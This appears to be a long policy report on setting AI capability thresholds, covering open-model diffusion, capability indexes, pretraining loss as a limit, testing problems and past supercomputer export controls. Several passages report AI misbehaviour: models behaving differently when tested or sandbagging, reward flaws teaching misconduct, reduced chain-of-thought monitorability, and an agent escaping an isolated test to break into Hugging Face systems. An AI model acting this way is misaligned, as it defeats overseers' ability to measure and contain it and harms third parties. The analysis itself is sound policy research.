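The reference models score 1 by definition. A 10-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 40-billion-parameter reference model scores 4. The researchers scored 51 open models and found that the highest score doubled about every 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, a trend they call the Densing Law.

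If capability density keeps doubling every 3.5 months, a task that needs a model with *N* parameters today will need *N* × 2^(−*t*/3.5) parameters after *t* months. After a year, a task that needed 400 billion parameters would need 400 ÷ 2^(12/3.5), or about 37 billion. In four-bit form, the weights would shrink from 200 gigabytes to about 19, which fits on a good laptop. If density doubled every six months instead, the task would still need 100 billion parameters after a year.

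The trend describes the best performers on a set of widely used benchmarks, so it has the same weakness as the general indexes. Small models may catch up on benchmark questions without catching up on long attacks or rare specialist knowledge. The researchers also studied base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions and use tools.

Later measurements generally show that capable models keep getting smaller, but they don't test the 3.5-month figure directly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open model that would run on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. Its score on a general index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, which the article describes as a doubling every 10.7 months. This rate can't be compared with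 the Densing Law, because a model that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as capable. The scores also came from full-precision models, and the compressed versions that fit on a laptop perform slightly worse.

Parameter counts have become harder to interpret too. Two models released in the same week of April 2026 scored 46 and 47 on that index. One has 27 billion parameters. The other has 284 billion but uses only 13 billion for each token, so it needs far more memory than the first but less computation per token.

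A reasonable guess is that routine frontier abilities take about a year to reach a good personal computer. The evidence on cyberattacks gives less reason to expect the hardest abilities that soon. But criminals needn't wait, since they can rent large computers or pay a company to run the model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's own price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half that of Claude Opus 5.5. The hardware matters mostly for oversight, because a hosting company can monitor how its customers use the model, which nobody can do when it runs on a laptop.

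### Access spreads while the frontier advances

Open models keep catching up with frontier models yet remain months behind. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains how both can be true. Better chips and training methods let developers get more performance for each dollar. More people can then afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and everyone can train a better model on the same budget (the performance effect). The largest investors therefore reach each new capability first and move on to the next while others catch up.

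Suppose a leading company spends 64 units on training, a smaller company 8 and an individual 1, and efficiency doubles every year. Multiplying each budget by the efficiency gives its effective training computation:

| Year | Leading company | Smaller company | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 512 | 64 | 8 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 512 | 64 |

If a dangerous capability requires 64 units of effective computation, the leader has it immediately, the smaller company after three years and the individual after six. The leader always has eight times as much effective computation as the smaller company, but restricting the leader alone would delay access to that capability by three years, however far ahead the leader was by then.

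In this model, people can use only what they train themselves, but open weights remove that limit. If the smaller company publishes its weights in year 3, the individual gets the capability three years earlier, without training anything. The second-best developer's decision about whether to release its weights therefore matters more than the cost of training.

Within eight days in December, AISI reported that OpenAI's newest model had taken control of AISI's hardest simulated company in every run, and that an open model had reached the level frontier models had reached in June. A lag of a few months is a large difference in ability when the frontier moves fast. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports AISI's February estimate that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model five months behind can handle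 tasks about half as long as the frontier model can.

The leader's advantage matters less if a task has a performance ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits. Classifiers did this with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so later models had almost no room to improve. If breaking into a badly defended network has a similar ceiling, an open model that reaches it is as dangerous to that network as any frontier model.

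### Removing an ability before release

A developer can also try to publish a model without one of its abilities. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

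The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of the process frank and unusual for a model launch, but notes that nobody outside the company could check the figures until the weights came out. AISI later found that the published model performed about as well as Mythos 5, which suggests that considerable ability remained.

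Removing an ability from a model has an advantage over training the model to refuse, because a user can't recover the ability just by persuading the model to cooperate. Someone with the weights and suitable data could still try to train it back in. Moonshot's figures also show how hard it is to separate attack skills from other skills. General improvements in programming and long-range planning probably account for much of the increase over Kimi K3, and a company would lose customers if it removed those improvements.

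### What a few months are worth

AISI calls the lag "preparation time". During it, defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. Project Glasswing is the best example of defenders doing this. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software during Mythos Preview's limited release.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and the repair reaches users. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines receive a repair each month, 3% are still exposed after a five-month delay. If halving that number takes a year, as it might with hospital equipment that staff can't easily switch off, 75% are still exposed after the same delay. The same restriction may therefore help browser users a great deal but hospitals only a little.

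Repairs can help attackers. Open-source projects often publish a correction in their code before users receive the update, and anyone who compares the old and new versions can work out what was wrong. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 did this with Firefox. It produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each, and they would have needed only one click from a victim. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Once open models can do this, software developers need to deliver repairs sooner after publishing them, and delaying frontier models for longer won't bring that about.

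Real attacks increased after the summer's open models appeared. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that on 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of "a marked rise" in attacks since September. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack. It also said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

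This suggests that basic precautions during a delay would help, and that many attackers don't need the best model, in which case restricting it would not have stopped them. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a wave of serious flaws disclosed that month. The Wall Street Journal reported that emergency responders were strained, which Lambert took as a sign of "the system working". Defenders were also using AI to find flaws, so the number of disclosures doesn't measure how much harm open models caused.

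Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued in June that open models had already made restrictions pointless. AISI's results suggest this was premature, since the best open model that month couldn't complete the simulated attack that Mythos Preview had finished in April. Delay also prevents some harm even if defenders don't use the extra time. Anterola and colleagues' central estimate was that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year, so delaying access by five months would avoid about $28 billion. If criminals could use GPT-5.5 instead, the delay would avoid only about $5 billion. Both figures are at least as uncertain as the original estimate.

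A delay of a few months helps least when the user a government fears doesn't depend on public releases. The estimates above start from the day a model or its weights became public, but Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Chinese military intelligence can get a Chinese company's model before the public does, an American restriction keeps the capability from it for less time than the public lag suggests. Delay also helps less where defence is inherently harder than attack. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. In such cases, delay helps only if governments use the time for other protections, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

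The June order gave defenders little chance to prepare because it kept Mythos 5 from everyone, including them, for two weeks. The limited release of Mythos Preview made much better use of the lag. An official who wanted to copy that release could give vetted defenders the model at once, test each major open-weight model as it came out, and review the wider restriction after about four months. Once an open model could do the same hard tasks, the restriction would no longer keep the capability from attackers, and the official would need another reason to continue it.

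## Can a threshold for combined capabilities be measured?

An official who wants to restrict a model because it combines several capabilities has to measure the combination. Testers can already score a model in one field at a time, though often only roughly. Turning several scores into a decision is harder, because the formula for combining them determines which models the rule restricts, and developers will adapt to it.

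### Three rules for the same scores

The simplest measures start from a capability profile. Suppose testers give three invented models these scores out of 100:

| Model | Cyber | Biology | AI research | Autonomy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 38.75 |
| B | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| C | 80 | 75 | 30 | 40 | 56.25 |

A rule that restricts any model with a score of at least 90 applies only to A. If the threshold is instead a mean of at least 60, the rule applies only to B, and if it is two scores of at least 70, the rule applies only to C. Better tests would not settle which rule is right, because the officials disagree about how harm happens.

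The earlier calculation about stages can make that disagreement explicit. Suppose each score is the percentage chance that the model completes one stage of a harmful project in that domain, and that the stages are independent:

| What the project needs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber only | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Cyber and biology | 19% | 42% | 60% |
| All four domains | 0.8% | 18% | 7% |

Each of the three models is the most dangerous for one kind of project. An official who mainly fears attacks that need a single skill should set a limit for each domain, as the companies' policies mostly do. One who fears projects that need two skills should count domains, and one who fears long projects that need every skill should prefer something like the mean. Supporters of the added-risk view would reject all three rules until they knew what other models could do.

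The rules also differ in how easily a developer can get around them. A's developer has to lower one score by six points, perhaps by removing some material from training. C's developer can avoid the rule by lowering biology from 75 to 69, which would leave the model almost as dangerous as before. B's developer has to cut more than 20 points in total, but can take them all from the field that customers value least. A mean also lets weakness in one field offset strength in another. If A scored a perfect 100 in cyber, its mean would still be only 40.

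A count depends on where officials draw the boundaries between domains. If they split cyber into finding flaws and exploiting them, and A scored 95 in both, then A would have two scores above 70 without being any more capable. A mean treats a point in biology as equal to a point in cyber. Officials could convert both into expected harm before averaging, but Anterola and colleagues could not produce a defensible figure for biology.

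Averaging reduces random error. Suppose the measured scores vary around the true ones with a standard deviation of 5 points, independently in each domain. The mean of four scores has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A and B are each 5 points over their limits, but the mean rule would catch B about 98% of the time, while the single-score rule would catch A only 84% of the time. The count rule would catch C about 82% of the time, because both of its high scores must be measured above 70.

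### An index built from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a more sophisticated way to get one number from many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that each model has a single level of capability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is how quickly scores rise as models improve. A standard curve of this kind is:

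score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit better scores 73%, and one four units better scores 98%. Ho and colleagues found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores for about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, so researchers can add harder benchmarks to the index as older ones stop being useful.

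The index measures general ability well enough to rank models plausibly, and in simulations Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But they admit that a single number oversimplifies capability. Two models can have the same index even if one excels at programming and the other is moderately good at everything. Progress can also be uneven across the component tests. When Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in four measures of capability, it found none in the one based on WeirdML. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not emphasised.

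For capability density, the choice of benchmarks matters more than the statistics. An index based mostly on mathematics and programming is a poor measure of what a model can do with viruses. Officials could build an index from tests of consequential abilities, but a model like A, with one extreme score, might still get a low index.

They would also have to stop companies from using their own versions. *Epoch AI*, an unofficial reference page about the organisation, explains that Anthropic adapted the method using hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. OpenAI's o3, for example, scores 147 on the public index and 149 on Anthropic's. The difference is small, but a legal limit could fall between the two figures.

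Even with one agreed index, some models would score close to the threshold. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.3 Codex a score of 156.2, with an uncertainty range of 153.7 to 159.7. If the threshold were 157, nobody could say with confidence whether the model had crossed it.

A developer who wanted a lower index could submit the model with less computing time or worse tools. Lowering the score of the product that customers use would be harder, since they would notice if it got worse.

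### Measures of breadth

Supporters of the density view might prefer to measure breadth directly. In 2021, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and several colleagues proposed a generality metric based on a curve showing how often a system succeeds at tasks of each level of difficulty. The area under the curve is the system's capability. The curve's spread measures how gradually success falls as tasks get harder, and the system's generality is 1 divided by that spread. A perfectly general system succeeds at every task up to some level of difficulty and fails at every harder one.

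Suppose one system completes every task up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder, while another completes half the tasks at every level up to difficulty 10. Both have a capability of 5. The first has a spread of zero and therefore infinite generality, while the second has a spread of 5 and a generality of 0.2. The second is probably weak at some kinds of task, which would not show up in an average.

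A rule could not rely on generality alone and would also need a minimum capability, because a weak system that completes every very easy task and nothing else also scores perfectly. Developers could also easily game the metric. If the developer of the first system made it fail a tenth of the tasks at every level, its capability would fall only from 5 to 4.5, but its spread would rise from zero to 1.5 and its generality would drop to 0.67.

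*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten areas, including reasoning, mathematics, memory and speed, and each area counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%.

This measure shows which broad mental abilities a system lacks, but not whether it is dangerous. A model that got better at understanding speech would gain points without becoming much more useful to an attacker. GPT-5 scored zero at storing new long-term memories, which suggests that a developer could stay under a limit by leaving this ability out of the model and supplying a substitute through outside software. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that such substitutes can hide a system's weaknesses, but they could also hide its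 strengths from a regulator.

### Pretraining loss as a limit

The most concrete recent proposal uses perplexity instead of these tests. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. The model reads a passage it has not seen and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is e^loss. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

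The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that, on OpenAI's own curve, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects the next set of new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that developers agree on common limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

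Loss doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks do, and a developer can measure it before the later stages of training. It also comes closer to measuring density than a test in a single field does, because better prediction tends to improve many abilities at once. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that models with the same loss tend to perform similarly on other tasks, even if they differ in size or amount of training text, but calls the relationship "far from absolute".

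However, loss does not show which capabilities a model has. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. An official could set a limit at 0.70 without knowing what a model at that level could do.

### What OpenAI's data show

METR analysed the 13 models in OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

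The change in pace matters a great deal for anyone setting a limit. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. At the recent pace, OpenAI would reach Pachocki's next range in about two and a half to four months, compared with 17 to 28 months at the earlier pace.

It isn't clear that the recent pace will last. gw (2026) argues in a forum comment, *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied all the accumulated improvements at once. If so, some of the acceleration was OpenAI catching up. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the shape of the curve might come from the measurement. OpenAI tested its models on its own code, and newer models have probably trained on more code than older ones.

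Capability indexes did not speed up in the same way. METR has suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Until someone explains the difference between the two trends, a regulator can't infer from a given fall in loss how much ability has risen.

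### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's losses and called the measure an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Both writers work for companies that such a limit would restrict, so neither is neutral.

Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The fullest account of the figures is in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report:

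| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |

The OpenAI and Anthropic losses are on different scales, so they can be compared only within each company. A loss limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's figures show a similar but smaller reversal, with the August model predicting text better than Opus 5.5 but scoring lower on the index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

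The second objection is that a developer can make the loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers pay only for what the finished model can do. A developer could change how training ends, add a second training goal, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. Very small changes would be enough. If a model gave every correct token 5% less probability, its loss would rise by about 0.05, from 0.68 to 0.73, which is roughly where OpenAI's internal model was in November.

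Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Flaws in a training exercise's rewards can teach a model to seek them by bad means, and 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic found evidence that such flaws had contributed to some recent incidents. In an automated audit of four Claude models, the smallest behaved worst, scoring 3.19 for misaligned behaviour, and the largest behaved best, scoring 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most aware of being tested.

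However, a limit on loss might keep models easier to monitor. Overseers rely partly on models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower loss can do more work without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts that this is a risk but expects the AI systems that do the monitoring to improve too.

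In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit on loss would slow progress if companies obeyed it honestly. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, newer ones gained about 6.9 ECI points a year, compared with 13.3 for the open-weight frontier as a whole. If this result carried over to closed models, the limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it would carry over, especially once companies put all their effort into the methods the limit still allowed.

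### Comparing losses across companies

A common limit needs a shared scale, which does not yet exist. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code. Their models also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token. For example, a passage with a total loss of 80 has a loss of 0.8 per token if a model splits it into 100 tokens, but 1.0 if a model splits it into 80.

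Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this part of the problem. Differences in training data are harder to correct for. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that training data and the method of dividing text into tokens largely determine how a model's loss on one kind of text relates to its loss on another, while model size matters much less. A company that trained heavily on code would look more advanced on a test made of code. For this reason, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) used task scores instead of loss to compare models trained on different collections of text.

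Ivanov's results are more encouraging. He measured perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences in tokens. The choice of text made little difference to the main result. An independent tester could keep a similar mixture secret and test every company's model on it. That would make comparisons fairer, though it would not stop a developer from deliberately making its model's loss worse.

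Officials who decide against using loss as a threshold cannot simply return to compute thresholds. Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. The California and New York thresholds would miss those models. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers.

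### One interface and several models

All these measures depend on officials knowing which model they are testing. But a company could offer a single interface with a router, a program that sends each request to one of several specialised models.

Suppose a company has four specialists, each with a score of 85 in its own domain and 20 in the other three. Tested separately, each has a mean of 36.25 and only one score above 70, so none crosses any of the three limits in the earlier example. Tested through the interface with a perfect router, the system scores 85 in every domain, which gives it a mean of 85 and four scores above 70. If the router chooses the wrong specialist for a tenth of requests, each domain score falls only to 78.5.

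Testing through the interface therefore gives a better measure of density. The tests should include tasks with steps that each need two domains at once, because a router may handle these badly even if it does well on requests that belong to one field. Four separate sets of questions would not reveal this weakness and might make the system look more dangerous than it is.

Officials would still have to test each model behind the interface, since a thief might steal only one. Routing can also hide an ability. Fable 5 passed suspicious requests to an older, weaker model, so testing only through the public interface would partly have measured the older model. Pretraining loss is an especially poor measure here because the interface has no single loss, and every specialist model behind it could stay within the limit.

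Whoever runs the router should arrange a test of everything one customer can reach through one account, and repeat it after replacing a specialist model or substantially changing the router. No company can test all the combinations that users assemble for themselves, which is one reason to set limits with some margin.

### Why test results can be wrong

Weak elicitation is probably the most serious error. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and testers with too little time, poor tools or a small computing budget will underestimate the model. If they obtain only nine tenths of each true score in the example, A's best score falls to 85.5, B's mean to 58.5, and C's two high scores to 72 and 67.5, so none of the three triggers the rule designed to catch it. Averaging across domains does not correct this, because the error goes in the same direction in every domain.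 Since scaffolds can add ability from outside the model, testers also have to state which tools they used and how much they spent.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual, or it might score worse on purpose if it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions. Anthropic's audit found that Fable 5.2 was more aware of testing than three smaller models, but did not establish that it hid any ability. One check is to look for inconsistent scores. If a model writes excellent software but fails at basic hacking, it may be hiding its ability, although its developer may also have removed that skill deliberately, as Moonshot tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Pretraining loss is probably less vulnerable to this problem, because developers measure it before the model learns to act as an assistant.

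Benchmarks become less useful for measuring capability as models improve. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. A legal threshold of 95% on such a test would never apply to anyone. AISI now has a similar problem with Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. When a model succeeds in every run, AISI can tell that the model's ability exceeds the level of the test, but not by how much.

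Tests with safeguards off and tests with safeguards on also measure different things, so neither can replace the other. Tests with safeguards off show what someone who steals the model or successfully jailbreaks it could get, while tests with safeguards on show what ordinary customers can get, assuming the testers try as hard as a real attacker would to get around the safeguards.

Testing without safeguards is risky. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in July for which OpenAI had relaxed some of its models' restrictions. An agent using a combination of those models got out of the supposedly isolated test, exploited an unknown flaw and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that it lost control of agents at least 80 times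 during testing. Anyone who requires such tests should also set standards for containing them.

### Who could run the tests

Developers know their models best and have the most access to them, but they also have the strongest reason to report a convenient result. Government bodies such as CAISI and AISI have fewer conflicts of interest and can keep classified questions secret. But their staff and computing budgets are limited, and a short testing period before launch leaves them little time to elicit a model's full capabilities.

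Embedded evaluators, like those Amodei proposes, could fill part of this gap. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to having them, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is starting a pilot with OpenAI, according to an announcement above its paper *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Kaplan wants such evaluators to test models that companies use only internally. These models may be stronger than any on sale. For instance, Anthropic's unreleased November model scored 186.3 on its index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

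How much access a tester needs depends on the measure. Anyone with an account can run an ordinary benchmark on a model available through an API, but measuring pretraining loss requires the base model, which companies rarely offer to customers. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's two November essays on the subject named an outside verifier. Without one, OpenAI and other companies would have to trust each other's figures.

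Two teams should test the model independently when a result is close to a threshold. The company could fund this through a public fee, so that it does not choose the testers or pay them directly. The testers should report their findings and methods, and leave the decision about consequences to an official who is accountable for it.

### What a published rule would contain

The published rule that Hoefer found missing could keep the test questions secret but would have to make the rest clear enough for a developer to apply to its own model:

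- It would name the domains, the formula for combining the scores and the limit.
- It would define the system under test, including routers and tools, and state the computing budget and the time testers have.
- It would say how uncertain a result may be before a second team has to repeat the test.
- It would state who decides, how quickly, and how a developer can appeal.
- It would say which changes to a system require a new test, and when officials will review the limit.

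The consequences could depend on both kinds of test:

| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Under the limit with safeguards off | The developer publishes a summary of the results |
| Over the limit with safeguards off, under it with them on | The public may use the model, but the developer must protect the weights and may not publish them |
| Over the limit with safeguards on | Only vetted users have access until the developer fixes the safeguards |

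Under this rule, Fable 5 would probably have started in the second row. Amazon's report would have required a new test with safeguards on, and the model would have moved to the third row only if the bypass gave users enough help to cross the limit. Officials would not have needed to decide whether the bypass was "narrow", and Anthropic would have known what it had to fix.

Kaplan prefers to track several measures together: a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Loss would still serve as an early warning. For example, a sharp fall in loss could require a developer to begin the full tests sooner, but would not by itself restrict the model. Developers would also have less incentive to manipulate the loss figure, since doing so would gain them only a little time.

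A limit on combined capabilities should also name the combinations it covers. "Two scores of 70" treats every pair of domains alike, but cyber and autonomy clearly reinforce each other in a network attack, while the link between cyber and biology is less obvious. Before adding a pair to the rule, officials could require a written account of a harmful project that needs both abilities, and a test of that project from start to finish. The list would then be short at first and probably limited to cybersecurity, where testers can already run whole attacks safely enough to measure them.

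## What earlier controls on computers, chips and encryption showed

The US government limited the performance of exported technology long before anyone proposed limits for AI models. Three of these controls led to arguments much like the current ones about AI. In the 1990s, officials measured each supercomputer separately, while buyers learned to link ordinary machines together. In 2023, officials rewrote a limit on AI chips to stop buyers from linking small chips together. They also tried to restrict encryption software that foreign companies were selling too.

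### The supercomputer ceiling

Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed approval to export nearly any computer to a communist country. Personal computers made this requirement impractical because factories around the world were producing millions of them, and the Commerce Department began lifting it for them in January 1985. The department kept its controls on the most powerful computers and coordinated them with Japan, whose manufacturers had begun to compete in that market.

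According to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments, the two governments controlled about ten of the fastest computers by name for seven years, under terms they did not publish. Manufacturers came to regard the licensing decisions as arbitrary. Anthropic could have made the same complaint about the June 2026 order, which also named products without stating a threshold.

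In 1991 the governments replaced the names with a number. They measured a machine's theoretical peak speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops), and the ceiling then rose quickly:

| Date | Ceiling in Mtops | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | Military users in countries such as Russia and China |
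| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian users in the same countries |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Both kinds of user |
| January 2002 | 190,000 (up from 85,000) | Both kinds of user |

The ceiling rose almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, doubling about every 13 months. It rose mainly because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics told President Clinton that the company's workstations now exceeded the supercomputer limit. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them.

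### When a ceiling can be defended

Goodman and colleagues wanted a method for choosing the number. They argued that the policy made sense only if three premises held: some problems of great importance to national security required very fast computers, hostile countries could make use of such computers, and the computers had features that made control possible.

These premises give a threshold two bounds. The lower bound is the speed of the fastest computer that governments cannot control or that countries of concern already have, because a threshold below it would burden honest sellers without keeping anything from an adversary. The upper bound is the lowest speed above the lower bound that a dangerous use requires, because a higher threshold would leave machines an adversary needs for that use uncontrolled.

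To find the lower bound, Goodman and colleagues considered each machine's size, price, unit sales and number of sales channels, and how easily a buyer could upgrade it. They assumed that a market took up to two years to mature after a product's launch. For the upper bound, they asked weapons designers and other specialists for the slowest machine that would do the job. Research and design uses started at about 7,000 Mtops, and military operations, such as defence against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000.

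In mid-1995 the lower bound was 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops, so officials could defend a ceiling anywhere between that and 7,000. But Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The first figure is above the level where the research uses began, and the second is above the level where both groups of uses began. Unless officials could point to dangerous uses that needed still faster machines, they would eventually have no defensible ceiling.

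The computing power needed for a given use also tended to fall as programmers found more efficient methods. A better scaffold similarly lowers what a use requires of an AI model. Goodman and colleagues recommended reviewing both bounds at least once a year.

Where officials set the threshold between the two bounds depends on what they value. Those who want to control everything they can will set it near the lower bound. Those who care only about dangerous uses can raise it to the level the next such use requires. Those who also weigh lost sales would exempt a class of machines if many customers want them and few dangerous uses need them.

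### What the auditors found

The government relied heavily on the study when it raised the ceiling in 1996. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that the study gave no empirical evidence that computers at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops were uncontrollable. The study's criteria were also vague, and the number of units sold at which tracking became difficult could be anything from 200 to several thousand. The study also did not assess what countries of concern could do with the machines, because the government had not collected the necessary data.

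The officials had not followed the study closely either. They set the ceiling for military users at 2,000 Mtops, well below the level the study called uncontrollable, and could not explain to GAO how they had chosen that ceiling.

GAO also found little foreign supply. American companies' subsidiaries dominated the overseas market, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. Russia, China and India had built their own machines, but GAO believed their capabilities were limited. So the early increases had more to do with the spread of American computers than with foreign competition. This distinction matters for AI, because people may get around controls by obtaining a leaked copy of the controlled product or by using an equivalent made by someone else.

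A later Energy Department study, summarised by GAO, complicates the idea of an upper bound by finding that a faster computer would help a nuclear weapons programme mainly if that programme also had good test data. India and Pakistan could make better use of machines in the 1,000 to 4,000 Mtops range after their 1998 nuclear tests, while a new nuclear state could design a simple weapon on a personal computer. The speed at which a computer became dangerous therefore depended on who had it and what else they had. Likewise, how capable a model must be to be dangerous depends on the attacker and any secret data they have.

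Goodman and Wolcott reassessed hardware controls with Patrick Homer in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), and judged them still viable but much weaker than before. It had become hard to find a use for computers that was extremely important, within a hostile country's reach, and impossible without a computer whose export could be controlled.

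### Clusters of ordinary machines

Goodman and colleagues had warned in 1995 that the system could collapse if the industry moved from single powerful machines to uncontrollable "building blocks" that buyers could combine. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had done this, linking readily available computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 Mtops, two and a half times the new ceiling of 28,000. One of the clusters GAO pictured was in India, a country subject to the ceiling. GAO called the control of individual machines "ineffective".

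The unit of measurement, Mtops, was also failing. Government and industry experts told GAO that it did not account for new processor designs or clustering. A Commerce Department advisory committee had examined three alternatives, but none would have solved the clustering problem.

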